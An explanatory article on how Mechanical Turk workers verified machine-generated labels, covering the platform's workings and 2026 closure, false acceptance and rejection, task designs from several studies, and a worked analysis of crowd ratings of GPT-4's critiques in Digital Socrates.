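# Crowd verification of machine-generated annotations on Amazon Mechanical Turk: interfaces and agreement measures

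## Mechanical Turk and the task of checking a machine's labels

Amazon Mechanical Turk was an online marketplace for very small jobs that Amazon opened in 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Businesses and researchers posted tasks that took seconds or minutes, such as judging the mood of a headline, and people around the world did them for a few cents each. For most of its existence, it was the usual place for researchers to buy human judgments in bulk, and many of those judgments were used to train computer programs to make the same judgments.

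As the programs improved, researchers who had once asked workers to supply labels could let a program supply them and pay workers to say whether the labels were right. A machine annotation is a label, marked span, link, score or written critique that a program attaches to an item. Verification is a person's judgment of whether a machine annotation is right. Papers that use the method often report that people "verified" the data, or that workers agreed with the machine in a high percentage of cases. The strength of this evidence depends on the question the workers answered and on how the researcher counted the answers.

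### How the marketplace worked

On Mechanical Turk, requesters posted tasks, called Human Intelligence Tasks or HITs, and paid workers to do them. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, describe a HIT as a form that could hold any number of questions, so one HIT might contain a single paragraph to classify or thirty pairs of words to compare. The requester set the payment for each HIT and how many different workers would answer it. With several answers to the same question, the requester could take a majority vote or an average and see where workers disagreed. Snow and colleagues point out that the site could guarantee only that the answers came from different accounts, because one person might break the rules and run several.

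Requesters could also set entry rules, which the site called qualifications. A worker might need to pass a short test or have a minimum approval rate (the share of past submissions that requesters had accepted). A requester could also limit a task to workers in certain countries, or to "Master Workers", a status that Amazon granted based on a worker's record.

Once a worker had submitted a HIT, the requester approved or rejected it. Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, the worker was paid on approval, a requester needed good cause to reject, and a rejection cancelled the payment. Amazon took no part in disputes between workers and requesters. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), a former worker's account, lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems that workers brought to Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group. A rejection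 cost a worker the fee and lowered the approval rate that the next requester might look at. Workers therefore had some reason to give the answer a requester seemed to expect, which in a checking task may well be the machine's label shown on the screen.

The agreement also required workers to use their own judgment and banned robots and scripts, a rule that became much harder to enforce once language models could do the tasks.

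Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sold access to the Mechanical Turk crowd through SageMaker Ground Truth, which organised the labelling of training data, and Amazon Augmented AI, which sent a model's output to people for review. According to AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, customers of either service chose Mechanical Turk from a list of worker types, picked a price per task from a menu and entered the number of workers per item. Ground Truth could merge the workers' answers into one label, but Augmented AI had no such step. AWS advised customers to match the number of workers to the difficulty of the job, since extra workers might make no difference on a simple one. Customers also had to declare that their data contained no personal information, or the job would fail.

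### The closure

Amazon stopped admitting new customers to Mechanical Turk on 30 July 2026. In late August a banner on the site announced that it would close. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner, and that most of the workers Kauffman came across heard the news from one another. Amazon followed with a bulk email on 27 August. Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) give 30 September 2026 as the date of permanent closure. Tasks that nobody had submitted by then expired. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, and any work left undecided was approved by default. Transaction histories, which researchers may need for the payment records of old studies, stay available until 28 January 2027.

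Amazon gave no reason for closing Mechanical Turk beyond an "assessment" of its services. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites the company's figure of more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but notes that the figure was not recent and that Amazon had not disclosed how many workers were still active. It also cites a worker organiser who describes years of decline, with many workers leaving for competing platforms. Many recent verification experiments recruited workers from one competitor, Prolific, so results from "crowd workers" in this field do not all describe the same population.

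Ground Truth and Augmented AI probably outlived Mechanical Turk and still run for existing customers, who must now bring their own workers or hire a vendor's. Amazon writes that the closure "also applies" to both services, but the only consequence it specifies is that customers can no longer choose Mechanical Turk workers for their jobs. AWS's *Label verification and adjustment* and *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* each carry a notice that the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026 but that existing ones may continue. Ground Truth never depended on Mechanical Turk alone, since customers can also use their own staff or an outside vendor, according to AWS's *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. Some of this documentation still lists Mechanical Turk as an option, so it predates the closure. Neither service appears in AWS's *Services in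 Sunset*, a list of products due to shut down, with entries up to 29 September 2026.

### Labelling from scratch

In 2008 it was unclear whether anonymous workers paid a few cents a task could do work that researchers had been giving to trained annotators. Snow and colleagues tested this on five language tasks for which experts had already produced reference labels, known as a gold standard. They posted the items on Mechanical Turk, collected ten independent answers to each, and compared the pooled answers with the experts' labels. The workers chose from fixed options or typed a number within a range, without seeing a proposed label.

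| Task | What the worker did | Items | Labels and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect recognition | Rated a headline for six emotions and for overall positive or negative tone | 100 headlines | 7,000 for $2.00 | On average, four workers together matched one expert |
| Word similarity | Scored how alike two words are, from 0 to 10 | 30 pairs | 300 for $0.20 | Correlation of 0.952 with the gold scores |
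| Textual entailment | Decided whether one sentence follows from another | 800 pairs | 8,000 for $8.00 | 89.7% accuracy; experts agree with one another 91% to 96% of the time |
| Event ordering | Decided which of two events came first | 462 pairs | 4,620 for $13.86 | 94% accuracy |
| Word sense | Chose among three meanings of "president" | 177 passages | 1,770 for $1.76 | 99.4% accuracy |

All 21,690 labels together cost $25.82, partly because the pay was very low. A worker earned two cents for scoring thirty pairs of words. Even so, ten workers finished the similarity task within eleven minutes of its posting, though the entailment task took 89 hours.

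Individual workers did worse than the experts. On the headlines, one expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with the other experts' ratings, while one worker's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts'. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly.) Pooling the workers' ratings narrowed or closed this gap, because mistakes that different people make for different reasons tend to cancel out. For fear, the average of ten workers still fell slightly short of a single expert. Snow and colleagues also found that, for affect recognition, a program could learn as well from workers' labels as from experts'.

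In the word-sense task, the workers' majority disagreed with the gold standard on only one of 177 passages, a sentence that began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today". The experts had mistakenly labeled this president as the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers voted against that label.

### Checking a proposed label

The same sentence can show how verification differs from labelling. A worker who labels from scratch reads the passage and picks one of three meanings for the word: an executive of a firm, the head of a country other than the United States, or the President of the United States. If a program has already tagged the word as "executive of a firm", a worker who verifies reads the same passage with the tag beside it and answers yes or no to "Is this the right label?" In 2008, nine out of ten workers labelled the Egyptian president correctly when no label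 had been suggested. Snow and colleagues had no reason to test whether as many would have rejected a wrong label if shown one.

Requesters had practical reasons to ask workers to check a label rather than choose one. A yes or no takes one click, and recognising a right answer should take less training than finding it among many. For their event-ordering task, Snow and colleagues used expert data that distinguishes fourteen relations in time between two events, but they reduced these to the two simplest, before and after. A checking task could in principle have kept all fourteen, since workers would judge one proposed relation at a time, though they would still have to understand what it meant.

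This is inferred from the form of the task, and the saving must vary a good deal between tasks. Someone checking the meaning of "president" still has to read the passage, so answering yes or no saves very little work, whereas someone checking the outline of every car in a photograph avoids all the drawing. Amazon's ready-made checking jobs fit that pattern, because the types that AWS lists for Ground Truth are all slow to produce by hand: boxes around objects, images coloured in by category, and several kinds of marking on video and 3D scans. Only the still images could go to Mechanical Turk, because AWS did not support that workforce for video frames or 3D scans. In *Image Label Verification*, AWS's checking job for still images, workers mark the existing labels as correct or incorrect, or rate their quality, and may add a comment.

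In Ground Truth, correcting labels is a separate type of job called adjustment. Workers on a verification job for still images cannot change the label. If they reject it, the requester learns that it is wrong but not what it should be, and somebody has to label the item again. If a program gets half its labels wrong, checking them all and redoing that half may well cost more than labelling everything from scratch.

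The change also required programs that were usually right, and for some tasks these existed early. Snow and colleagues report that the best automatic system of the day reached 98% accuracy on the word "president", or three or four mistakes in 177 passages. A requester who has such a system and pays ten people to label every passage is mostly paying for answers the system has already given. It seems more sensible to let the program label everything and pay people to find the mistakes. But a worker's "yes" is then less informative, because the correct response is "yes" about 98 times in 100 and a worker who clicks "yes" without reading will be right just as often.

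### False acceptance and false rejection

A worker who verifies can go wrong in two ways, and they do different damage.

| | Worker confirms it | Worker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine annotation is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **The machine annotation is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

If a worker confirmed that the Egyptian president runs a company, that would be a false acceptance. If the program had instead tagged the word as the head of a country and the worker had answered "no", that would be a false rejection. Some papers call these errors undercorrection and overcorrection.

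If a worker rejects a correct label, the label is either discarded or reviewed again, which takes time but may reveal the mistake. A wrong label that a worker accepts is usually not reviewed again, so it stays in the data marked as approved by a person.

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong annotations that workers confirm, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones they reject. The acceptance rate is the share of all annotations that workers confirm, correct or not. Suppose a program labels 1,000 items and gets 20 wrong. If workers confirm 970 of the 980 correct labels and 15 of the 20 wrong ones, the acceptance rate is 98.5% and the false rejection rate is about 1%, but the false acceptance rate is 75%.

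The workers' answers give the requester only the totals of the table's two columns, here 985 confirmed and 15 rejected. To divide the 985 into right and wrong labels, the requester needs separate evidence of which are which. The requester could use expert labels for a sample of the items, or seeded errors, which are known mistakes that a researcher plants among the machine annotations to count how many the workers catch.

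## Which part of the output the worker is asked to confirm

In the example of a program that labels 1,000 items, every label was either right or wrong. Machine annotations are often more complicated because one annotation can contain several claims about an item. Suppose a program checks an article for mistakes and finds the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899". It marks the date, labels it a factual error, adds an explanation that the tower opened in 1889, rates the seriousness of the error 4 out of 5, and links to a web page as its source. The requester has to choose the unit of confirmation, which is the part of the output that a single answer from a worker covers. It can be the whole annotation or any of its parts.

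| Part | What the program produced | What a "yes" confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A mark on "1899" | Something is wrong at this spot | What is wrong with it |
| Category | "Factual error" | The mistake is of this kind | What the right date is |
| Explanation | "The tower opened in 1889" | The stated reason is right | How much the mistake matters |
| Score | 4 out of 5 | The mistake is about this serious | Whether the explanation is right |
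| Supporting source | A link to a web page | The page gives the date 1889 | Whether the page can be trusted |

A yes to the question "Is this annotation correct?" does not show which parts of the annotation the worker confirmed. One worker may answer yes after seeing that the date is wrong, without opening the link. Another may answer no because the rating of 4 out of 5 seems too harsh, and the requester will not learn that the program had found a real mistake.

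If each of the five parts is right 90% of the time and errors in the parts are independent, careful workers who require all five to be right would accept only 59% of the annotations, while equally careful workers who check only the marked date would accept 90%. Asking about each part separately removes this ambiguity but takes workers longer, so researchers have usually picked the one or two parts that mattered for their purpose.

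### A location in an image

Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, asked people to confirm only an object's location. They wanted to train programs to find objects such as dogs or birds in photographs, which normally requires people to draw a tight box around each object. In earlier work, Mechanical Turk workers had needed 26 seconds to draw a box, or 42 seconds with quality control. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a program propose the box instead. They already knew which kinds of object each photograph contained, so people did not need to confirm the category.

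The five annotators came from the researchers' university, not from Mechanical Turk, and had learned from examples what counted as a good box. Each saw the photographs for one kind of object in sequence, with the proposed box drawn on top, and pressed 1 for yes or 0 for no. The correct answer was yes if the overlap between the proposed box and the true box was at least half of the total area they covered. A box of the right size passes this test even if it is a third of its width too far to the left. A yes therefore confirmed only the object's approximate location, and checking for exact outlines would have required a stricter question.

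The program learned from the confirmed boxes and proposed a new box wherever the annotators had rejected one. An answer took 1.6 seconds on average, or 2.2 seconds when the overlap was close to the threshold. The rate of incorrect yes answers was 14.8% and the rate of incorrect no answers was 8.5%, so the annotators were slightly too lenient. Almost half of their mistakes involved objects that filled less than a tenth of the picture.

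After 5.8 hours of checking, the program had placed its box correctly in 83% of the photographs, up from 43% without human help. A detector trained on these boxes scored 45% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 51% for one trained on hand-drawn boxes. Drawing those boxes would have taken 33 to 53 hours. The annotators' mistakes did little harm to the detector because most involved boxes that were nearly good enough. The same error rates would be more worrying if the checked boxes were used as the reference for testing other programs. Mechanical Turk workers without the annotators' training might also have made more mistakes.

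### A name and its link

An entity linking program marks the words in a text that name a person, place or thing (the location) and links them to a Wikipedia page (the identification). In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers check such links in eight collections of documents. The links came from two programs, E2E and REL, and from the reference annotations that people had made for each collection.

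A worker saw a short text with the marked names in yellow, clicked on a name to see its linked Wikipedia page, and chose one of three actions. "Verify" meant that both the marked words and the link were correct. "Modify" meant that the link was wrong, and the worker had to search for a better page. "Remove" meant that the marked words did not name anything that should have a link. The researchers could therefore tell whether a rejection was due to the marked words or the link, and most were due to the link.

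One worker checked each text for each source of links. Each HIT paid $3 and contained twenty texts, one of which was a test with three known answers. The researchers kept only the work of people who passed the test. They collected 167,432 annotations for $6,520.

Under the usual scoring, a program gets credit only when it marks the same words and picks the same page as the reference. Both programs did far better when workers judged their output directly. Workers confirmed the programs' links about as often as the reference links, and more often in many collections. When both programs and the reference produced the same annotation, three workers each saw it once, and two or more of them declined to confirm it in fewer than 5% of these cases.

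The comparison between the programs and the reference seems fair, since the workers used the same screen for all three and the researchers assigned the work at random. The high acceptance rates are harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues point to the default effect, people's tendency to go along with an option already presented to them. They also distinguish between an answer a person would verify and the answer that person would have given. A worker who sees a plausible link has no particular reason to look for a better one, and a program's link to a famous page may be easier to confirm than a reference annotator's correct link to an obscure one.

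Workers could not add names that a program had missed. Ding and colleagues chose this design to keep workers focused on checking, but it limits what the results can show. In the ACE2004 collection, workers confirmed 96.4% of the reference annotations, the highest rate of the eight collections. Yet when the researchers pooled the annotations that workers had confirmed from the reference and both programs, nearly 65% of them were missing from the reference, so a high acceptance rate did not mean that the reference was complete. Any name that all three sources had missed would be absent from the pool too.

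### A fact and the sentence behind it

In an earlier Mechanical Turk study, *Non-Expert Correction of Automatically Generated Relation Annotations* (Gormley, Gerber and colleagues, 2010), workers were asked to confirm that a sentence stated a given fact. The researchers needed example sentences to train programs that extract facts about people. Their program took facts from the online database Freebase, for example that J.R.R. Tolkien was an author, and searched a collection of documents for sentences that contained both "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "author". People had to check the results because many such sentences mention both without stating the fact.

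Workers saw one sentence at a time, with a proposed relation below it, a list of their earlier answers on the left and the instructions on the right. They chose among three answers:

- The sentence expresses the relation. The example in the instructions was a sentence about James, who has lived in Tucson for eleven years, with the relation that Tucson is James's residence.
- The sentence does not express the relation. If Samuel first met Divya in 1990, it does not follow that she is his spouse.
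- The relation makes no sense. If Soojin was born in January, January is not her birthplace.

A yes here confirms that the sentence states the fact, not that the fact is true. The correct answer would still be yes even if James had really moved to Phoenix.

Each HIT held seven machine-generated examples and three control examples with known answers. Five workers completed each HIT, and each worker earned five cents for it. In total, 352 workers completed 1,815 HITs for just under $100, and the median time per example was 10 seconds.

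Two of the researchers also judged 247 of the examples. They agreed with each other on 81%, but with the majority of the workers on only 60% and 70%. Where one of these researchers judged that the sentence did not express the relation, 284 of the workers' 560 answers (51%) were "expressed". Where the same researcher judged that it did, 109 of the workers' 670 answers (16%) were rejections. If this researcher was right, the workers' false acceptance rate was about three times their false rejection rate.

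Gormley and colleagues suggest that workers disagreed because the examples were difficult. Workers may also have judged whether a fact was true instead of whether the sentence stated it. The proposed facts came from a database and were probably mostly true, so a worker who knew that a politician was French might accept a sentence that merely mentioned the politician and France. The differences between relations are consistent with this explanation. Pairs of workers gave the same answer 67% of the time on nationality, which a sentence can easily suggest without stating, and 83% of the time on who someone's children were, although there were only 12 examples about children.

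The control examples did not reveal the problem. The majority of workers got 93% of them right, but the false ones were much too easy to spot, with relations such as "New Zealand is the gender of John Key". Discarding workers who did badly on the controls or answered several questions in under three seconds each moved the majority's answers closer to the researchers' judgments, but agreement was still well below that between the two researchers.

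### A generated sentence and its sources

In a long answer from a language model, some sentences may be well supported and others not. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge such answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence. The answers were to 480 questions, some of them medical, and came from seven systems, including several versions built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Some answers were strings of direct quotations, and others were free summaries. Thirty-one workers passed a screening task and took part, at about $16 an hour.

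For each answer, a worker went through three kinds of screen:

1. The worker read the whole answer without its citations and rated its fluency and its usefulness from 1 to 3.
2. The worker saw the answer again with one sentence highlighted and the cited sources beside it, with the cited passages also highlighted. The question was "Do the sources of the citations together support all information in the sentence?", and the worker chose yes or no.
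3. For the same sentence, the worker ticked every citation whose source supported at least some of the information.

The worker then repeated the second and third screens for the next sentence. A timer measured how long each yes-or-no decision took.

One of Gemini's sentences shows why the researchers asked two questions about the sources. Gemini wrote that a Lana Del Rey song came out in 2013 as part of the soundtrack to *The Great Gatsby*. The cited passage confirmed that the song was on the soundtrack, but not that it came out with the soundtrack in 2013. The correct response was to answer no on the second screen and tick the citation on the third. A requester who asked only whether the citation was relevant would have counted the sentence as confirmed.

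The gap between results for whole answers and for their individual sentences was even wider. Workers found Gemini's answers about as useful as the more concise summaries that GPT-4 had written from selected quotations. Yet citations fully supported only 15.0% of Gemini's sentences, usually because the others had no citation. The figure was 43.4% for a version of GPT-4 that answered first and then received citations from a separate Google tool. A high rating for the whole answer therefore did not indicate whether a reader could check its claims. Worledge and colleagues warn that convincing answers may lead people to believe poorly supported claims.

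Workers did not need to consult other websites, and the researchers assumed that the sources were reliable, so even a yes on the second screen did not mean that the sentence was true.

Smaller units have their own problems. Sentences that reworded their sources took over 40% longer to check than direct quotations, and sentences from the version with citations added afterwards took up to three times as long. A requester who paid a flat fee per sentence would pay the least per minute for the sentences that took longest to check. Workers also mixed up the two questions. Worledge and colleagues reviewed 136 citations that workers had left unticked and disagreed with the worker on 48. In 16 of these, the worker had apparently rejected a citation for not supporting the whole sentence, which was what the previous screen had asked about.

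### Answer formats

After choosing the unit, the requester must decide what answers to allow.

| Format | What a rejection tells the requester | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Something is wrong | Somebody else has to find the right answer |
| Yes or type of error | How the annotation is wrong | Each answer takes longer |
| Yes or no, with a correction | What the worker thinks is right | Saying no takes more effort than saying yes |
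| Choice among candidates | Which candidate the worker prefers | The right answer may not be on the list |
| Graded scale | How bad the annotation is | Workers may not use the scale consistently |
| "Cannot tell" as an extra option | Which items need an expert | Workers in a hurry can hide behind it |

Yes-or-no questions cost the least per answer, and requesters can partly offset their weakness by asking more people. For *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), a Google collection of labelled photographs, annotators confirmed whether a proposed kind of object was present. Google took the majority of seven answers from an outside crowd, but used only three of its own trained annotators for difficult categories such as ginger beer, and one for easy categories.

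Requesters can also split a vague yes-or-no question into two precise ones. *ImageNet-D* (2024) is a test set of computer-generated images that show objects in strange materials and settings. To confirm each object, it asked Mechanical Turk workers whether they could recognise the object and, separately, whether it could be used as that object. Workers practised on two images with the answers provided before judging up to twenty others.

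Asking for more detail is not always worth the time. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a version with five buttons, which let annotators say what the box contained: the object (yes), only part of it, all of it plus background, part of it plus background, or none of it. In simulations with perfect annotators, the program needed fewer checks to find objects. But real annotators took 2.4 seconds per answer instead of 1.6, and total checking time rose to 7.7 hours without improving the detector.

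Corrections are more useful when somebody will need the right answer anyway, as with the "Modify" button for Wikipedia links. But a worker can accept an annotation with one click and must do a search to correct it, which may encourage false acceptance. An optional comment field partly avoids this problem but yields fewer corrections.

GATE, a toolkit for processing text, includes tools for asking workers on the crowdsourcing platform Figure Eight to choose among candidate labels. Workers see a marked name with several possible labels, and the requester can add "none of the above" and a field for suggesting another answer. The user guide recommends shuffling the options, because workers who notice that the most likely one always comes first may pick it every time. A requester can also have one option selected in advance, which makes the task close to a yes-or-no check. If workers disagree,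 the requester can ask again with only the options that at least one worker chose the first time.

Graded scales suit qualities such as usefulness that have no clear threshold, but a grade depends partly on what else the worker has seen. Worledge and colleagues had workers rate the same type of answer in two rounds, alongside answers from different systems each time, and the average ratings shifted. They had to collect all the fluency and usefulness ratings again with the seven systems side by side.

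The relation and entity-link tasks and the checks on boxes and citations had no "cannot tell" option. Workers who were unsure had to guess, and the requester could not separate their guesses from confident answers. Leaving an item blank does not solve this, because a blank may mean "no", "unsure" or "not looked at". In tasks where workers mark names in a text, GATE removes part of this ambiguity by making them tick a box to confirm that there is nothing to mark.

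### Images with several valid labels

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that researchers have long used to train and test image-recognition programs, allows only one label per photograph, chosen from 1,000 categories. This is awkward when more than one label is correct, as with a photograph of a terrier and a soccer ball. ImageNet's creators searched the web for each category and used the search term as the proposed label for every image returned. Mechanical Turk workers then saw a grid of images and selected those that contained an object of that category. They did not know the other categories and were told to ignore any other objects in the picture.

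Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested how much this check could confirm. They took 10,000 ImageNet photographs and gathered about 14 possible labels for each: the ImageNet label and the top predictions of ten image-recognition programs. They then repeated the original check on Mechanical Turk for every label. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with a definition, a Wikipedia link and a question such as "Which of these images contain at least one object of type Lhasa", and ticked the images that matched. At least five images in each grid were controls that ImageNet already listed under the category. Nine workers checked each grid, and each earned 20 cents for it.

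For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers selected some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label. Some of these selections may well be correct, because more than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from several categories. But workers often accepted as many as ten labels for a photograph in which they saw only one object. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker asked whether a small shaggy dog is a Lhasa has little reason to say no. The same worker might also say yes to a similar breed, although at most one of those answers can be right.

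Tsipras and colleagues then changed the question. For the 6,761 photographs where another label seemed plausible, nine workers saw a short list of candidate labels side by side. They chose the labels that applied, with only one per object, and identified the main object. They settled on far fewer labels than before. The one-label rule explains some of the drop, but different workers could still have chosen different breeds, and they mostly did not.

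The new answers also disagreed with labels that workers had confirmed when ImageNet was made. Those workers were asked "Does this image contain X?" and could correctly answer yes even when X was not the label they would have chosen. In 650 of 2,156 photographs with several objects, the majority chose something other than the ImageNet label as the main object. For example, workers readily confirmed that a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, was present, but many considered the military uniform to be the main object.

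The search engine therefore influenced ImageNet's labels more than the human check might suggest. If a search for one breed returned pictures of another, workers were unlikely to catch the error. Their leniency also makes it hard to use this question to compare good programs. Tsipras and colleagues found that workers accepted the best programs' predictions almost as often as ImageNet's own labels, much as workers did with entity links. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels with a more careful procedure and found that the original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones.

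Even when workers are shown alternatives, the right label may be missing from the list. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag labels that were probably wrong in ten popular datasets, including ImageNet. Five Mechanical Turk workers saw each flagged item with example images of two categories, the existing label and the program's alternative, and could choose either label, both or neither. The researchers counted the existing label as wrong if fewer than three workers thought it applied.

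Of 5,440 flagged ImageNet photographs, 2,916 failed this test. The four options distinguished problems that a yes-or-no check would have lumped together. The majority of workers preferred the program's label in 1,428 cases, saw both objects in 597 and saw neither in 293. The remaining 598 cases had no majority.

Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review a sample of the flagged photographs with the same four options. The experts and the workers found errors at almost the same rate, 41.4% and 42.2%, but they chose different corrections. Workers chose the program's label for 24.7% of the photographs and experts for 17.7%, while experts answered "neither" more often, in 10.6% of cases against 6.4%. The researchers suggest that the experts knew of a better label not shown on the screen. The experts had looked up unfamiliar categories and spent 67 seconds on each photograph, while the workers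 spent 5.

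## A worked case: confirming GPT-4's critiques of explanations

The five-part annotation about the Eiffel Tower was invented, but Mechanical Turk workers have judged similar real ones. In *Digital Socrates*, Gu, Tafjord and Clark (2023) studied how well language models explain their answers to multiple-choice questions. A model can choose the right answer for a bad reason, so its test score doesn't show whether its explanation is sound. Writing a detailed critique of every explanation by hand would have taken a long time, so the researchers had GPT-4 write the critiques, then paid workers to judge them.

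GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, and the researchers used the latest version they could get, gpt-4-0613. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* (2026) scheduled that version to shut down on 23 October 2026, and Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported four days later that OpenAI had switched off the old GPT-4 versions. Researchers can still recheck the stored critiques but can no longer generate new ones with the same model.

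### The five parts of a critique

Four "student" models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2) answered questions that tested grade-school science and common sense, and explained their answers. For each answer, GPT-4 then received the question, the correct answer, and the student's answer and explanation, and wrote a critique in a fixed format.

In one question, Dennis notices that his lawnmower's engine is noisy and gets very hot. The student has to choose what best describes the heat and noise: a change in phase, thermal expansion, an increase in entropy, or mechanical advantage. GPT-3.5 reasoned that noise and heat are forms of energy that result from turning the fuel's energy into mechanical energy, and so chose mechanical advantage. The correct answer was an increase in entropy. GPT-4's critique, in paraphrase, was as follows.

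| Part | What GPT-4 wrote |
|---|---|
| Main flaw | The claim that the noise and heat come from converting fuel into mechanical energy |
| Flaw category | Incorrect information |
| General suggestion | Noise and heat are energy, but most machines give them off as waste |
| Specific suggestion | Here they represent an increase in entropy, not mechanical advantage |
| Score | 2 out of 5 |

GPT-4 chose the category from a list of eight: a misunderstood question, no justification, incorrect information, missing information, incorrect reasoning, incomplete reasoning, an answer that contradicts the explanation, and irrelevant material. If it found no significant flaw, it wrote "None".

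This critique is hard to judge. The score seems fair, and the specific suggestion leads to the right answer. But the statement GPT-4 marked as false is close to true, since an engine does give off heat and noise as it turns fuel into motion. The explanation's bigger problem is arguably that nothing in it leads to mechanical advantage, so "incomplete reasoning" would be the better category. A worker who thought so would have had to weigh GPT-4's doubtful choice of main flaw against its good advice.

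### What the worker did

Gu and colleagues admitted only workers in the United States who had Amazon's Masters status and an approval rate of at least 95%, and paid them about $15 an hour. Each HIT contained one question with one explanation, and the worker went through it in this order:

1. The worker read the instructions, which described an ideal critique, defined the eight categories and gave four examples of critiques of different quality. They also included a written warning about rejection.
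2. The worker marked the categories of any significant flaws in the explanation and scored the explanation from 0 to 5.
3. Only then did the machine's critique appear. The worker rated it 0 (bad), 1 (mostly bad, with something useful), 2 (mostly good, but open to improvement) or 3 (very good).

Workers had to choose a category and score before seeing GPT-4's, so GPT-4's choices could not influence theirs. They gave the rating from 0 to 3 while viewing the critique, which could have influenced it.

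The warning gave workers a reason to be careful. It may also have made a 2 attractive to unsure workers, since that score is favorable to the critique but leaves room for criticism.

Much of the workers' instructions repeated GPT-4's prompt, including the category definitions and the advice not to be too picky about a reasonable explanation. This made the two sets of answers comparable, but workers and GPT-4 may have overlooked the same small mistakes because the researchers had told both to do so.

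In the training data for two smaller critique models, one worker judged each of 3,240 GPT-4 critiques. The researchers kept only critiques rated 2 or 3, so a single worker's rating could exclude a critique. In the evaluation data, three workers judged each of 270 explanations, and each worker rated three critiques of it, one from GPT-4 and one from each of the smaller models.

No worker or expert had rated most of the critiques in the dataset, although Gu and colleagues describe it as human-verified and put its size at around 13,000 entries. According to the file list published by their employer, the Allen Institute for AI, people had judged the 3,240 entries in the training part, the 270 in the evaluation part, and 198 that experts had edited. Together these make up 28% of the 13,278 entries.

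### Ratings of the whole critique

Workers rated 92% of GPT-4's critiques as good. The figures for the two smaller models were 82% and 75%.

Gu and colleagues counted a critique as good if the average of its three ratings rounded to 2 or 3, so its ratings had to total at least five out of nine. A critique could therefore pass with ratings of 1, 1 and 3, although two of the three workers found it mostly bad, and fail with ratings of 0, 2 and 2, although two found it mostly good. The released files contain every worker's rating, so other researchers could apply a stricter rule or count how many of the good critiques scored 2 rather than 3.

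The 270 explanations were also not typical of the evaluation data, where none of the three models had found a flaw in 57% of explanations. Gu and colleagues considered these cases less interesting and included only twenty, or 7% of the sample. To estimate a rate for the full set, they assumed that all the "None" critiques were correct, which raised GPT-4's figure from 92% to 96%. They write that the workers' answers supported this assumption, but twenty cases are few for a claim about more than half of the data. If one in ten "None" critiques were wrong, a random sample of twenty would still contain no errors about 12% of the time.

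Workers rated GPT-4's critiques next to those of two weaker models, which may also have raised the 92% figure. Worledge and colleagues found that such comparisons can shift ratings of cited answers.

Experts rated 86% of GPT-4's critiques as good, about 6 percentage points lower than workers did. The experts judged a different set of critiques, which may have been harder or easier, so this gap does not measure how often workers wrongly accepted a critique. To estimate that, the researchers would have needed experts and workers to rate the same critiques. The experts were also two of the paper's authors, so they knew the guidelines better than any worker could but were not independent of the project.

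### How much overlap chance produces

The flaw categories seem to offer better evidence, because workers chose theirs before they saw GPT-4's. GPT-4's category overlapped with the workers' categories in 81% of cases. The workers also seemed to agree with one another, since at least two of the three shared a category in 91.9% of cases.

Random answers would also often overlap. Suppose three workers each pick at random from nine options, the eight flaws and "none". The second worker's pick differs from the first's with probability 8/9, and the third's then differs from both with probability 7/9. All three picks therefore differ in 69% of cases (8/9 × 7/9), and at least two match in the other 31%.

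Real workers would choose "none" more often than any single flaw, because many explanations are fine. Suppose half of all picks are "none" and the rest are spread evenly over the eight flaws. Then 33% of the time, one worker picks "none" and the other two pick different flaws, and 8% of the time, all three pick different flaws. In the remaining 59% of cases, at least two workers pick the same option.

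Workers in the study could also mark several flaws, and every extra mark is another chance to match.

| How three workers answer | At least two share a category |
|---|---|
| One random pick each, all nine options equally likely | 31% |
| One random pick each, "none" half the time | 59% |
| Two random flaws each, out of eight | 89% |
| Workers in the study | 91.9% |

The 89% is an extreme case, since careful workers would often mark one flaw or none. Chance agreement is probably well below that, and the workers almost certainly agreed more often than they would have by chance. How much more often depends on how many flaws they usually marked, which other researchers could work out from the released files.

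Even without the problem of chance, the 91.9% is a poor measure of how often two workers agreed. Two workers picked at random would agree 92% of the time if all three matched in each of those cases, but only 31% of the time if just one of the three possible pairs matched.

GPT-4's 81% has similar problems. GPT-4 gave one category, for the flaw it identified as the main one, while three workers could give several between them, so it could match them by naming a flaw they considered secondary. Some categories are also hard to tell apart. In another question, for example, a pencil tip keeps breaking on the paper, and the student has to say whether the pencil or the paper is weak. Llama 2 chose the paper. GPT-4 and one of the smaller models quoted almost the same sentence as the main flaw, but GPT-4 labeled it incorrect reasoning and the smaller model labeled it a misunderstanding.

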